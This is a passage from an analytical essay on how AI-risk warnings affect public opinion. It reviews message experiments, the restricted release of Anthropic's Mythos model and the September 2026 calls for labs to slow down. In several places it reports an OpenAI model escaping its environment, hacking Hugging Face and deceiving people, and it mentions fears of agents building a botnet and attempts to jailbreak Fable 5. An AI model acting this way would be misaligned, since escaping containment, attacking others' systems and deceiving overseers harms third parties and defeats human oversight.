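The median exaggerates the change because the survey offered only seven ranges. Kestin and Soares counted the range from 40% to 60% as 50%, and the next one up as 70%. The median is the answer of the middle person, here the 45th of 89. When that person ranks close to the border between two ranges, a few people changing their answers can move the median by 20 points. Most of the 89 did not change their answer, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

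The audience was also unusual because its members had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a poll that July and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. This self-selection could have made the measured effect either smaller or larger. People who already put the risk near 100% had little room to go higher, but people who chose to attend may have been unusually willing to listen. We can't tell how people who stayed at home would have reacted.

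Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 129 answered the first survey, and 40 of those did not complete the second, which introduced a second kind of selection. Some of the 40 may have left because they disliked what they heard. If none of them had changed their minds, the average increase across all 129 would have been about four points instead of six.

Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of attending a talk. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey, and spending an hour thinking about a question could itself change their answer. Kestin and Soares could have taken more registrations than there were seats, admitted people by lottery, and sent the same two surveys to those who lost. The answers from those who lost would show how much people's views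 drift between surveys without the talk. A second audience that heard only the case against extinction would help to show whether the content of the talk mattered.

People who knew less changed their estimates of existential risk more. Those who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates by 12 points on average, those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by three, and the ten self-described experts lowered theirs by four. This fits the idea from the nanotechnology research that people who know little shift most toward a prominent cue. The match is tentative because only 15 people were in the group that had heard a little, and two of the experts accounted for all of that group's change. Participants also reported their prior knowledge only after the event, when an hour of unfamiliar arguments might have made some feel they had known very little.

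### Which messages people say would make them act

A message can change someone's estimate of a risk without making them want to act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI in October 2025 and asked which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The study used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

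They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. Each message therefore came up a little over three times per person. Pollsters like the method because it prevents people from calling everything important, which they can do when they rate items one by one.

Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children. Weapons did moderately well, and existential risk came last overall. In the breakdown by Trippenbach and colleagues, existential risk was last or second to last for most groups but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although they state in their summary that it did worst "across all demographics".

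MaxDiff measures only how messages compare with each other. If the existential messages persuaded 20% of people to sign a petition and each of the others persuaded 25%, the existential messages would rank last but still be useful. They would also rank last if the figures were 1% and 2%, but then none of the messages would be much use. Trippenbach and colleagues did not count signatures or letters, and they had no control group that saw no message, so their results cannot show whether any of the 18 messages would get people to act.

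Because each theme had only three messages, a single message could also change a theme's score. The mental health average was low largely because of one message, in which a speaker says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. People picked the other two mental health messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. Better-written existential messages might also have scored higher, but they would have needed to improve a lot to catch up.

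The researchers, who come from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, want the public to demand tougher rules on AI. In the summary of the Centre's *From catastrophic to concrete*, they recommend their strategy because it "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change". They consider existential risk real and say that warnings about it moved them. But they had a theory about why extinction messages fail, and they wrote or chose the messages that tested it.

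That theory holds that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to relate to a danger outside their own experience. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI. They point to Google searches for "AI extinction", which stayed low even at their peak, when the 2023 statement came out, whereas searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after news reports about teenagers who had died. Those searches measure attention, but a person could search for news of a death out of sympathy or curiosity without wanting the government to act.

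Their plan is to win support by focusing on jobs and children, then pass rules such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that the process could stop at age limits for chatbots. Jobs were their most successful theme, but people in their focus groups rarely connected the threat to their jobs with politics, and many saw retraining as their own responsibility. If that is typical, the jobs message may not be the one that gets people to write to a politician, even though they call it the most compelling.

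The ranking is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, because an extinction headline can make catastrophe seem somewhat more plausible to people who would still choose to sign a petition about jobs.

### When people hear both sides

Most of these studies gave people one side of an argument, but outside a study people usually hear the other side too. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested the effect of competing arguments using two subjects unrelated to AI, limits on urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Some participants saw arguments from one side and others saw both, and the arguments varied in strength. Strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel each other out, and an argument's strength mattered more than how often people encountered it.

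One-sided experiments may therefore overstate how much a warning changes opinion in a real debate. If the effects of the two mock articles from May 2024 simply added up, someone who read both would be 0.40 points more negative than the control group (−0.80 + 0.40), half the effect of the risk article alone. But the effects might not add up, because a reader who has just finished a warning may dismiss the promises that follow, or may see the warning as one opinion among several. No participant read both articles, so their combined effect is unknown.

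*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a poll in which the firm Change Research told 2,702 registered voters that stricter rules on AI might cause the United States to lose its lead over China. A majority still preferred stricter rules. This partly answers a doubt about the Fox News and Reuters/Ipsos polls, which had not mentioned that drawback. The poll was not an experiment, so it can't show how much mentioning China reduced support. That would require asking a random half of the voters the same question without mentioning China.

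Market researchers at Engagious also used arguments from both sides, and changed who delivered the warning. Their *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants listened to a script in favour of AI safety rules and an optimistic script against them, turning a dial up or down to show how they felt about each passage.

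In the first round, the safety script supported its warning of catastrophe by citing the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked other systems and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious judged that the story had a sizeable persuasive effect.

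The comparison is weak evidence that a real event persuades conservatives better than a famous executive does. Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, replacing the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising and openly admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. A few focus groups also cannot represent the country, and members of a group influence each other. A proper test of the messengers would give thousands of people the same warning and attribute it at random to Altman, a politician from either party, an independent scientist or nobody. In an online experiment on AI's environmental effects, messages from a scientist and a journalist had similar effects, but this may not hold for executives and politicians, who have a company to promote or an election to win.

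Participants in the first round supported six policies, including government testing and a compulsory way to switch off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were more willing to accept these specific measures than "more regulation" in general. This again suggests that people can want rules on AI for reasons unrelated to extinction, and that a campaign can get the policy it wants even if it fails to alarm them.

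The optimistic script did badly with participants, who did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy and rejected the idea of AI as an endlessly patient tutor for children. Engagious called it the "opposition script", so the people who tested it were looking for the best way to argue against it. If companies wrote and tested their own case for AI, it might do better.

A more basic problem with partisan message tests is that the messages may be untrue. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people and found that 69% expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to be harmful. In the same survey, 44% were optimistic about the future of AI and 41% were pessimistic. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, accuses the pollsters of leading with the 69% figure and burying the near-even split. It also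 objects that they tested a political advertisement claiming that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then measured how far it moved voters toward Democratic candidates.

The first complaint is partly about emphasis, since a person can expect superintelligence to be harmful and also expect that nobody will build it soon. The second, more serious complaint is that the 75% figure is inflated. ITIF argues that mainstream economic research has produced no estimate close to it. If that is right, the experiment measured how people respond to an inflated figure, and an accurate figure might have a much smaller effect. Because the outcome was support for candidates, a shift would also be weak evidence of what voters thought of AI.

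### How long the effects last

The studies differ in what they gave people and what they asked afterwards, so we cannot rank them by the size of their effects.

| Study | Exposure | Outcome | Main result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines with short texts | Ratings of AI's capability, likelihood and impact | Catastrophe seemed more within AI's capability, with no consistent fall for immediate harms | People who read no headlines |
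| Mock articles, May 2024 | About 400 words | Expectations and support for regulation | Expectations fell by 0.80 and support for regulation rose by 0.21 after the risk article | People who read only a definition |
| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday packet | Excerpts from three articles | Views on society, control, work and testing | More negative on society and testing, unclear on control | The same people before reading |
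| Kestin and Soares | About an hour in person | Estimated probability of catastrophe | The mean rose by six points | The same people before the event |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Short messages in sets of four | Choice of most and least compelling | Jobs and children first, existential risk last | Other messages |
| Engagious | Spoken scripts in focus groups | Dial ratings and discussion | A real incident persuaded conservatives better than executives did | An earlier round with a different script |

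All of these experiments measured the outcome in the same session as the exposure, so none can show whether a change lasted. The published results also include little data on behaviour. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they tested the distraction hypothesis with ratings.

Without follow-up measurements, it is hard to connect these results with the national trend. Concern in Pew's surveys has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, although the warnings have continued and warnings change opinion in experiments. This may be because each warning's effect fades and the next warning replaces it. Suppose a warning adds 8 percentage points to concern, and half of any remaining effect disappears each week. After a single warning, the effect is down to half a point in four weeks. With a new warning every week, the total effect approaches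 16 points just after each warning (8 + 4 + 2 + 1 and so on) and drops to about 8 just before the next. Concern would rise over the first month or two and then level off, even though each warning still added 8 points.

With these invented numbers, a flat line is equally compatible with warnings that persuade people, warnings that do nothing, and warnings and reassurances that cancel each other out. Researchers could narrow down the explanations by sending a random half of their participants a new message each week and surveying everyone again a month after the last message. If the effect fades, the two halves should by then give nearly the same answers.

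## Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos: a warning, an advertisement or both

Researchers wrote or chose the warnings in most of those experiments. Outside a study, a warning about AI often comes from a company that sells it, and listeners have to decide how far to trust that company. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Some people saw the decision as a sensible precaution and others as an advertisement. The case is useful because outsiders could test part of the claim, which nobody can do with a forecast of human extinction.

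### A model kept from the public

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

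Anthropic gave access to Mythos to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to repair flaws before other models with similar abilities became common. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens (short pieces of text) they put in and $125 for each million they got back.

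Anthropic used several frames at once. It warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", promised that the same abilities would make software safer, and argued that the United States and its allies had to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, sided with the company the same day. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier called the release a marketing stunt. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was boasting of a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. The complaint was fair in April, because the restriction kept most independent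 experts from checking Anthropic’s reason for it.

OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, comparing it to someone who has built a bomb and offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million" (Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 2026). He was wrong about the money, since Anthropic was giving away usage worth $100 million. But free credits can still win customers, and Anthropic had already published the price those customers would pay later.

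Altman also said that OpenAI would lean towards broader releases. About two weeks later, OpenAI offered its own security tool, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). This policy was looser than Anthropic's, because OpenAI restricted only a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, while Anthropic held back the whole model. But OpenAI had still accepted that some hacking abilities should go to defenders first.

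On 9 June Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement. It released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for selected users. Anthropic said separate AI systems would detect risky requests, such as those about hacking or biology, and pass them to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that it still cost twice as much as the company's Opus models.

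Only two months had passed since Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were good enough. The company had not changed its position, since it had said in April that it hoped to release such models widely once it had better safeguards, though a sceptic could take the short gap as a sign that it had exaggerated the danger. It is harder to tell whether the new safeguards were adequate. Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards whatever the request, without finding one. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

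### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI had done something similar seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent English, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Anthropic's Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI at the time and co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

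The full release of GPT-2 did not cause the flood of fake news that OpenAI had feared, so many people reasonably remember the warning as a false alarm. But the lack of misuse could also mean that the staged release worked, so it doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. Convincing machine-written text became cheap and common a few years later, so the worry may have been premature rather than silly.

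The claims about Mythos are easier to judge than those about GPT-2, because an attempt to break into a test system either works or fails, while the damage from fake news depends on how readers and websites respond. The commercial stakes were also more obvious with Mythos in 2026. Anthropic announced its restriction together with a price list, whereas OpenAI gave GPT-2 away, so its caution brought publicity but no direct sales.

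In both cases the delay gained little time. Two young researchers from Brown University published their own version of the full GPT-2 in August 2019, before OpenAI released the original. In May 2026 a source told Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with Mythos.

### What outsiders found when they tested the claim

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review distinguishes between finding a vulnerability and developing an exploit, which means working out how to use a known vulnerability to crash a program or take control of it. An attacker needs to do both.

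Epoch AI combined about 15 security tests into an index of exploit development. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models equal, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models were close to the maximum score on the older tests.

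Britain's AI Security Institute also found a clear improvement, calling the model "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts at one simulated network attack, while every other model failed each time. But Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

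The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Epoch AI found that newly recorded flaws of high or critical severity at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. However, Anthropic's credits had probably also greatly increased spending on the search. May's count was 3.62 times the baseline, so if spending had, hypothetically, tripled, the number of flaws found per dollar would have risen by only about a fifth.

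Users' reports differed too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that previous models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably came more from raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. It also concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype".

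These findings do not show why Anthropic issued the warning, because a true claim can still be an advertisement. For example, if independent tests support the claim that a model is too dangerous to sell openly, a bank's security team will be more interested in it.

### Why a company might warn about its own product

Company leaders may simply believe what they say. Altman said in June 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. OpenAI did not exist yet, so he had no model to promote. However, Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, which quotes the remark, says Altman was probably joking.

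Actions that cost a company money are better evidence. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It was evidently willing to lose business over a principle, though the principle concerned how people use AI rather than whether AI might escape control.

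According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly believe that their strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones. Since these employees were not writing advertisements, their fears suggest that the public warnings are at least not invented for marketing.

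The argument that Anthropic's warnings are marketing rests largely on their timing and on who stood to gain. In early June, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reports that both companies warned at about the same time of AI that could design its own successors, and raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called the talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing", meaning promotion before a share listing.

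Major companies and governments had been "clamoring" for the restricted models, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). They were probably responding to both the warning and the models' abilities.

In September, after the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned and called for a pause, the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain. In its report, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes says calls for caution seem intended to please investors before the listings and the midterm elections. He argues that a reputation for safety can also win a company better deals with chipmakers and suppliers of computing power, which makes it harder for smaller competitors to catch up.

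The timing is weak evidence of a motive. Both companies were releasing models every four to six weeks and had given warnings for years, so almost any listing date would have fallen close to a release or a warning.

The remaining explanation is that companies warn about distant dangers to influence the rules. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making. In 1953, American cigarette executives decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives instead shift attention to future catastrophes. *Nature*'s editors made a similar charge in 2023.

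Kayser-Bril's best evidence comes from Europe. In 2021 the European Commission did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. A few months after that, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

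The order of events fits the argument, but ordinary lobbying about costs and competition could have produced the same result. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines do not distract readers, but they did not study lawmakers, so their finding does little to answer Kayser-Bril. A better test would compare the companies' warnings with what they ask for in private. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accuses companies that signed a public letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, of fighting to weaken or block safeguards.

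In the Associated Press report, Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, observed that the companies wanted to set the terms of their own audits and choose the evaluators, and were not asking for more oversight by the center. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and fears catastrophe himself, thought the companies were redirecting political will that could have done some good.

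By 30 November Amodei was asking for more, suggesting that Congress could require independent audits and give the government power to block training or releases. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to propose this, but one that wanted to burden its competitors might. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can absorb fixed costs that startups can't. If an audit cost $20 million a year, for example, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with sales of $20 billion and 200% from a startup with sales of $10 million. Exempting small companies would largely answer Sacks's objection, but it would also exempt small models that someone could download and misuse.

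### What the warnings have cost

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. It had restored access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

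The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition until a government believed it. Anthropic said officials had acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It considered the method narrow and believed the same method would work on GPT-5.5. Others saw the order as further punishment for the dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's warnings may have made the order easier to justify, but we can't tell whether the government would have acted without them.

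Company leaders' words also appeared in a lawsuit. On 12 November four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, accusing them of breaking California's unfair competition law. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), the non-profits want the court to stop each company from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than its best current one.

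Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the plaintiffs cite comments by Amodei and Elon Musk about AI's potential to destroy civilisation. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four, and that Musk spoke in 2023 of "civilization destruction". The plaintiffs also quote a document that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator two days before the lawsuit, in which the company said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. That passage is poor evidence of either fear or marketing, because companies list every risk they can think of in such documents to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits.

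The lawsuit burdens the companies even if they win, but only part of that burden comes from their warnings. The plaintiffs also rely on incidents, such as the July escape in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and they might have sued over those alone. They also sued Meta, none of whose leaders had signed the extinction statement, so staying quiet evidently did not keep a company out of court.

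### How much a warning should change a listener's mind

A sacrifice can reveal what a speaker believes if only a sincere speaker would make it. Economists call such a sacrifice a signal. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose any company gains 10 units of publicity and influence by issuing a warning, and a sincere company gains another 15 from the prospect of preventing harm. The sincere company will warn if it expects to lose less than 25 units by doing so, and an insincere one only if it expects to lose less than 10. If the loss is 5, both warn; if it is 15, only the sincere company does; if it is 30, neither does. A loss is evidence of sincerity only if it exceeds what an insincere company would gain, so a list of the labs' troubles is not enough to prove that they are sincere.

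Now suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere. The listener also thinks a particular danger has a 40% chance of being real if the company is sincere, because the company may have seen evidence of it, and a 10% chance otherwise. Before any warning, the overall chance of danger is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. If every sincere company would warn, the chance that a company that warns is sincere is:

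0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × share of insincere companies that would also warn)

| Insincere companies that would also warn | Chance that the company is sincere | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 25% |
| Half | 67% | 30% |
| None | 100% | 40% |

If all companies would warn, the listener learns nothing from a warning and should stay at 25%. Someone who moved to 40% because they took a warning as proof of sincerity, then discovered that warning was profitable for every company, should return to 25%. The argument about motives doesn't justify going lower, because a profitable warning isn't evidence that the product is safe.

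Even if only sincere companies would warn, a warning should raise the listener's estimate that the danger is real to no more than 40%, since sincere people can be wrong. An independent test can change that estimate much more. Suppose a test gives a positive result 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. A listener who starts at 25% and sees a positive result should move to 75% (0.225 ÷ 0.30), whatever they think of the company's motives. That makes Epoch AI's review more useful than the argument between Altman and Anthropic, at least for judging what Mythos Preview could do.

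The example is crude because it allows only two kinds of company. A real company can believe its warning and also benefit from the publicity, so listeners would need to know whether it would have given the warning without the publicity. The costs of restricting Mythos Preview included two months of wider sales and the expense of supplying free usage, while the benefits included worldwide attention and dozens of large organisations trying the product. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the benefits outweighed the costs.

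The losses a company suffers from a warning are evidence of its sincerity only if it expected them when it spoke. Anthropic probably did not foresee in April that it would have to switch off its models in June, so that loss is weak evidence of its sincerity. By 30 November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI knew that plaintiffs would quote their warnings in court, and they repeated them anyway. But by then they also stood to gain more, because the Democrats had won back Congress and new rules on AI had become more likely.

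## September 2026: a resignation, the labs' call to slow down, and what the polls recorded

On the evening of 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic because he thought the industry was endangering everyone. He resigned before his shares vested, so his warning is harder to explain as advertising than a company's warning about its own product. Just over two weeks later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI addressed the UN Security Council. Pollsters began asking Americans about the danger within five days of the resignation, so public reaction can be examined more closely than in the spring of 2023.

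### What Coxon did and did not allege

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted seven posts by Coxon. In the first, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes a later post, in which he said many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

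Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons in his thread, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reproduces at length in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the risks well but believed that nobody else would behave responsibly, and concluded that they had to get there first. He was fairly optimistic about coordination and thought the summer's hacking incidents had made it easier for American labs to agree on a pace. But he thought avoiding a global race might still require a sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

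The thread did not expose any hidden wrongdoing, although some headlines called Coxon a whistleblower. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon did not call either company's safety work fake, but thought it was inadequate for the pressure the researchers were under. Mint reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but was worried about what would happen as the pressure grew. His central claim was therefore a forecast, which outsiders could not check as they could a leaked document, so they had to decide how far to trust him.

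The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* explains that Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own any of their stock, and Coxon left after four. An insincere critic could have waited two months, collected the shares and then posted the same thread. Coxon kept his stake in OpenAI, but he accused OpenAI too, so he could expect any effect of the thread on that stake's value to be negative. This is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he was right, because his colleagues had access to similar information and most of them stayed.

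### The labs' response

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, gave a figure of 70% if there was no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal. The two estimates could both be correct, since Hubinger gave only a minimum and Williams attached a condition. Neither man gave a calculation that an outsider could repeat.

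According to paddo, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for wanting to slow down. He writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

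His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
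3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

The one-sentence warning Amodei signed in 2023 had no specific remedy, but in the essay he proposes one that would restrain his own company. His proposal is still much milder than the pause letter's, because "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

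Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman went further and said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, because of safety questions, according to Kommersant's *Politico*. That decision bears on the suspicion of marketing.

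At the Security Council's meeting on 23 September, Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* also quotes Yoshua Bengio, who called the dangers "real and imminent". Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists Amodei's requests: a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger verification and an international system for reporting serious incidents. The American delegation opposed a global regulator, and President Trump had already rejected a slowdown.

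### How many people noticed

The Free Press Journal reported more than 115 million views for Coxon's posts, and Mint reported more than 125 million. By 13 September, paddo put the total at 169 million. That was 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which implies about six million views for Leike.

View counts are a poor measure of how many people read a thread. X counts each time it displays a post, so one person can produce several views. If the 169 million covers all seven posts, someone who read the whole thread could account for seven views. The count is also worldwide and includes people who scrolled past. The comparison with Leike is more informative than the total because both figures have the same flaws, although X may have changed how it promotes posts in the meantime.

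The Straits Times reports that 69% of American adults in a Reuters/Ipsos survey ending on 20 September said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. This measures attention to the companies' statements, not to Coxon. The figure is probably too high, since people do not like to seem uninformed, even in an online survey. "Followed" can also mean anything from reading Amodei's essay to hearing a headline on the radio. Even so, if two-thirds of adults say they followed the news, it reached far beyond the people who discuss AI on X.

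But in Gallup's open question that autumn, only 1% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem. Even if only half of the 69% had really followed the news, at least 33 in 34 of those who did would have named something else. This is a rough estimate because the two polls questioned different people at different times, but no plausible correction would make the two figures similar.

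Neither measure shows how sharply attention rose. The 69% cannot be compared with an earlier figure, because it concerns a single story. To measure the rise, a researcher would count news stories and searches about AI risk for each week from July to December, and separate stories about catastrophe from the much larger number about AI companies' shares and products.

### What each poll asked

Several organisations polled Americans on AI in the second half of the month. Politico hired the London firm Public First, whose results appear in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). CBS News published its poll in *Will AI harm humans?*, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

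| Poll | Interviews | Sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great a risk there is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will |
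| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 adults | AI's effect on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
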